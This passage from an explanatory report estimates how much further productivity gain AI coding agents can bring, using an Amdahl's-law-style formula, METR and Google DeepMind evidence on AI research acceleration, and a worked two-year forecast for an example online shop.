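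Some of this may be because colleagues are similar rather than because they influence each other, and engineers may take a manager's use of the tool as an instruction. Engineers who had merged more code beforehand were also more likely to keep using the tool. Those who had created at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of regular use than those who had created none.

For the shop, this suggests starting with a few whole teams that already write a lot of code, and having their managers and respected developers show real work, including failed attempts. Buying one licence in each department would leave the first users with nobody to learn from. But if colleagues who review each other's code adopt agents together, their review loads will rise at the same time, so each team should agree on size limits for changes and set aside review time before it gets the tool. If the shop gives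 teams the tool in random order, the later teams can serve as a comparison group, and the shop can check whether the review queue is growing before everyone has the tool.

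## Estimate how much gain remains

A better model, cleaner code and a shorter review queue each speed up a different part of a developer's job. The remaining gain from each depends on how large that part is and on whether the team can substitute one kind of work for another. A company can forecast the gain by putting its own figures for both into a short formula, although some of the inputs are hard to measure.

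### A formula for the whole job

Suppose a feature takes the online shop ten hours without AI, with four spent writing the code and six on everything else, such as agreeing on the request, reviewing the change and releasing it. If an agent makes coding ten times as fast, the four hours shrink to 0.4 and the feature takes 6.4 hours. The shop then works 10/6.4, or 1.56 times, as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other six hours would remain, so the shop could work at most 10/6, or 1.67 times, as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

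Amdahl's law assumes that every feature needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, a team can sometimes replace one with the other. When code is cheap, the shop could build two versions of its spreadsheet button and see which one customers use, instead of holding another meeting about it. A formula that Kwa published in July 2026 allows for this:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

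U is the uplift in total output, β is the share of working time that people spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster they now code. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but U approaches g^β as σ approaches 1.

The table uses the shop's figures, β = 0.4 and g = 10. The last column is the gain so far divided by the gain from instant code.

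| σ | Uplift now | Uplift with instant code | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 50% |
| Approaching 1 | 2.51 | No limit | None can be given |

σ matters only when the speed-up is large. If coding were 1.2 times as fast, the uplift would be 1.07 at σ = 0 and 1.08 as σ approaches 1. Economists often use a shortcut called Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the logarithm of each speed-up by the share of time the task took before. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that this assumes demand for a task rises by 1% when its cost falls by 1%, which here means a σ of 1. The shortcut therefore works well enough for autocomplete but may greatly overstate the gain from a fast agent.

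The formula also assumes that people move the hours they save to where they are most useful, whereas the earlier pass-through calculation held human effort at the later stages fixed. With σ at 0.25, the shop's uplift is 1.70 if its developers move their time freely. If they keep spending 40% of their time coding, the uplift is only 1.19, because they produce far more code than the rest of the process can use. Some teams could therefore gain a lot from the tool they already have by changing how their developers divide their time.

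### When most of the gain is already taken

A manager who believes the shop has already had most of the benefit is right if σ is near 0, coding is already much faster, and the other six hours can't change. With β = 0.4 and σ = 0, the shop has half of the possible gain once coding is about 2.7 times as fast. After that, each new model adds less than the last. Going from a tenfold speed-up to instant code would raise output by only 7%.

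Few of the trials found a speed-up as large as 2.7. The developers who returned for METR's second trial worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI, and even Peng's freelancers worked only 2.26 times as fast. Those figures cover whole tasks rather than coding alone, and agents have improved since. Still, a team that measures similar speed-ups has probably not achieved most of its possible gain, even under Amdahl's law.

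The belief is also wrong if the other work can speed up. Suppose better specifications, tests and AI review cut the shop's other work from six hours to three. A feature then takes 3.4 hours and the uplift is 2.94, so output is 88% higher than with the fast agent alone. If coding took no time at all, the uplift would be 3.33, a gain of 233%. The shop's original gain of 56% is 24% of that attainable gain. The share falls from 84% to 24% only because the forecast for the other work drops from six hours to three.

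### METR's estimates for Anthropic

Kwa applied the formula to Anthropic's researchers, starting from the eightfold rise in the code each contributor merges. This rise isn't the same as g, because people who can code faster may also spend more or fewer hours coding. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

A different σ hardly changes the uplift. At σ = 0.5, researchers would move much of their time out of coding, so they would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be 2.75. At σ = 2, they would spend more time coding, so a speed-up of 4.8 would be enough, and the uplift would be 2.91.

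But Amdahl's law doesn't fit these figures. If half the job stayed the same and every piece of research needed code and other work in a fixed proportion, code output could at most double. So either Anthropic's researchers can partly replace other work with code, or at least three-quarters of the code they now merge adds nothing.

The estimated uplift depends much more on β than on σ. Kwa sets β to 0.5 because that is roughly the median of what people say is reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If σ is 1, the uplift is 1.87 with a β of 0.3 and 4.29 with a β of 0.7.

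Kwa also considered that AI may help more with low-stakes code than with important code. That lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function (the central figure from METR's early-2025 trial), the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. But the estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

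METR has since studied a different question, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the models' performance on well-specified tasks is probably improving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

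Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

If models improve twice as fast, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by more than that, because progress also depends on computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that they would have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times by now, since the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Kwa gives labour slightly more weight relative to computing power and calculates that researchers would have to work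 about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. These estimates are deduced from assumptions about how people and computers combine, and nobody has timed the researchers.

The online shop can't use any of these multiples to estimate its own gain, because Anthropic's researchers use models before the public can, know the tools unusually well, and run many experiments that a program can score. The estimates still suggest that a large gain is possible where people have reorganised much of their work around agents.

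### The case for large further gains

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

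METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's original analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals about four months of progress at the current pace, so it makes little difference to a forecast for the next two years.

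An agent that can work for 27 hours instead of three needs fewer instructions, which raises g, but under Amdahl's law further increases in g soon bring the shop very little. Agents would have a larger effect if they took on the work that people do before and after coding.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this might happen by comparing agents to employees gaining experience. A beginner fixes an export button that someone else reported as broken. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. If agents progress in the same way, AI would also speed up design and then planning.

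This raises β in the formula, if β now stands for the share of the old job that AI can do. Suppose agents take over half of the shop's other six hours and also do that work ten times as fast. β then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With σ = 0, the uplift rises from 1.56 to 2.70, and the ceiling doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. A calculation that treats β as fixed leaves out this gain, which could be the largest one.

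The rapid improvement of AI reviewers in Yang's test is one sign that this has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the finding is weak evidence for anyone outside the company.

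Falling prices should also help, because teams could afford to have agents check every change several times. At about $3 per review, reviewing each of the shop's 26 weekly pull requests five times would cost $390 a week, or $39 if prices fell by 90%. But in Yang's test, using several agents caught only slightly more bugs. Cheaper models mainly let more teams afford existing uses, and do less for a team that already uses the best model as much as it wants.

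### The case for slower gains

AI's role in coding has grown sharply at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without clearly speeding up the whole development process. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of the laboratory's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September. Yet Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automatic while people remained involved.

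About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. This is a share of changes, not of work, so two short corrections to an agent's work count as much as a day of rewriting. Estimating how much time the agents save would require Google to publish the hours people spend on each change.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

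Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each model while the overall pace stays close to its earlier trend, perhaps because each improvement takes more work than the last. The pace may also have picked up after the October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measured speed-up, and a company selling new models benefits from the claim. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, but it is a poor basis for a two-year forecast.

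Models also seem to improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. METR's November tests included open-ended tasks such as designing evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code a program can test but less well where success is unclear or takes months to appear.

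Much of the shop's other six hours, such as deciding what customers want, is work of this kind. If agents take over testing and most of the code reading but not those decisions, β might rise to 0.6 and stop there. Under Amdahl's law, that would limit the uplift to a factor of 2.5.

### Gains that arrive late

A small gain today can also be an early stage of a larger one. Demirer and colleagues relate their results to a long debate about computers. The economist Robert Solow helped start it in 1987 when he remarked that heavy investment in information technology had done little for productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later explained this with what they called the productivity J-curve.

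Companies get the full benefit of a broadly useful technology only after they have invested in new skills and ways of working. That investment takes time but doesn't count as output, so measured productivity stalls or falls at first. It rises later, and may then be overstated because the earlier effort doesn't count as an input.

Suppose the shop's output is 100 a quarter and an agent raises it to 115. For the next two quarters, the team spends 15% of its hours on tests, training and clearer specifications, and output drops to about 98 a quarter. After that, it rises to 130. Compared with using the agent and changing nothing else, the shop produces about 35 less in total over those two quarters and 15 more in each later quarter, so it makes up the lost output a little over two quarters after the work ends. A manager who looked only at the second quarter of that work would think the agent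 had slowed the team, because output was below the original 100.

A permanent limit could produce the same disappointing early figures. If only two people can ever approve payment changes, for instance, no amount of training for everyone else will help. The following data would help to tell a delay from a limit:

| What to compare | If the gain is delayed | If the limit is permanent |
|---|---|---|
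| Early and late adopters on the same date | Early adopters finish more | Little difference once both have settled in |
| Companies that invest in tests and training, and companies that don't | Investors pull ahead after some months | Both level off at about the same gain |
| Hours of non-coding work per finished feature | Fall as new routines take hold | Stay about the same |

Comparing companies on the same date holds the available models constant, whereas following one company over time would mix the effect of its new routines with the effect of better agents. Early adopters may be better run to begin with, so the most convincing study would randomise the order in which teams get the tool and the time to reorganise.

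Current evidence doesn't show how much gain remains. The larger rise in resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's revised data is consistent with a delayed gain, but it could have other causes, such as better agents. Reviews had also slowed, so that stage did not yet show the improvement that new routines should bring. The GitHub study followed developers for only 30 weeks after adoption, which may be too short a time to see a company reorganise.

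A limit that lasts for years may still be temporary, because a later model may take over the work that causes it. A company should therefore forecast the gain over a fixed period, such as two years, rather than estimate a final ceiling.

### Calculate a range

The shop can make such a forecast in an afternoon once it has the timings described earlier.

1. Estimate β, the share of time that developers spent coding before they had AI. Old calendars and issue records help, but they won't give an exact figure, so use a low and a high value. Don't use today's share, because the tool has already changed it.

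2. Measure g, today's coding speed-up, by timing similar changes with and without the agent. Include the time spent writing prompts and correcting the result. Leave out review by colleagues, which belongs to the other work.

3. Choose a range for σ. The GitHub study's 0.25 is a reasonable middle value, although the data behind it are weak. Kwa argues that σ must be at least 0.5 for Anthropic's researchers, because a lower value would mean that they now code at least 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time on it. Chen and Stratton's revised figures point the other way. Companies produced 44% more lines with 22.7% less coding labour, so coding was about 1.86 times as fast, while the ratio of coding labour to review labour fell by 46%. If companies divided their labour sensibly, that implies a σ close to 0 between coding and review. The true value could be higher, because AI-written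 code may simply need more checking.

4. Forecast two speed-ups for the end of the period, one for coding and one for the other work. To include a speed-up h for the other work, replace (1 − β) in the formula with (1 − β)h^(σ−1).

5. Calculate the uplift now and at the end of the period, and divide the second by the first. The result is the gain that remains within the period.

Suppose the shop measures a threefold coding speed-up today and no speed-up in the other work. The table shows its two-year forecast. Each row changes one input from its middle value and leaves the rest unchanged.

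| Input | Low | Middle | High | Remaining gain, low to high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time once spent coding (β) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% to 57% | Records from before adoption |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 41% to 57% | Published estimates and the shop's own time logs |
| Coding speed-up in two years (g) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33% to 58% | Replays of past tasks with successive models |
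| Speed-up of other work in two years (h) | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 21% to 121% | Trials of AI review, better tests and clearer specifications |

The shop's output would rise by another 48% if every input were at its middle value, 5% if every input were low, and 187% if every input were high. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside that range. But the shop should plan for the whole range, because a budget that depends on the 48% could fail badly.

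The last row of the table shows that better information about the non-coding work would help most. Raising the coding speed-up from fivefold to twentyfold adds much less than doubling the speed of that other work. If the shop has time for only one experiment, it should test whether agents and better specifications can shorten review and planning, and leave the comparison of two good coding agents for later.

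These figures measure output, and the extra features may be worth less than the old ones. The shop should lower the range if customers ignore many of its recent features, then subtract the cost of licences, training and clean-up work. It should repeat the calculation after about six months. If g has doubled by then and h hasn't changed, the low end of the range is the better estimate for the next year.

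The shop should also compare the formula's result for today with its own records. At the middle values, a threefold coding speed-up should already have raised output by 40%. If finished features have risen by only 15%, either an input is too optimistic or the hours that developers save on coding aren't going to the work that needs them. In the second case, the shop could still gain about 22% with the tool it already has.
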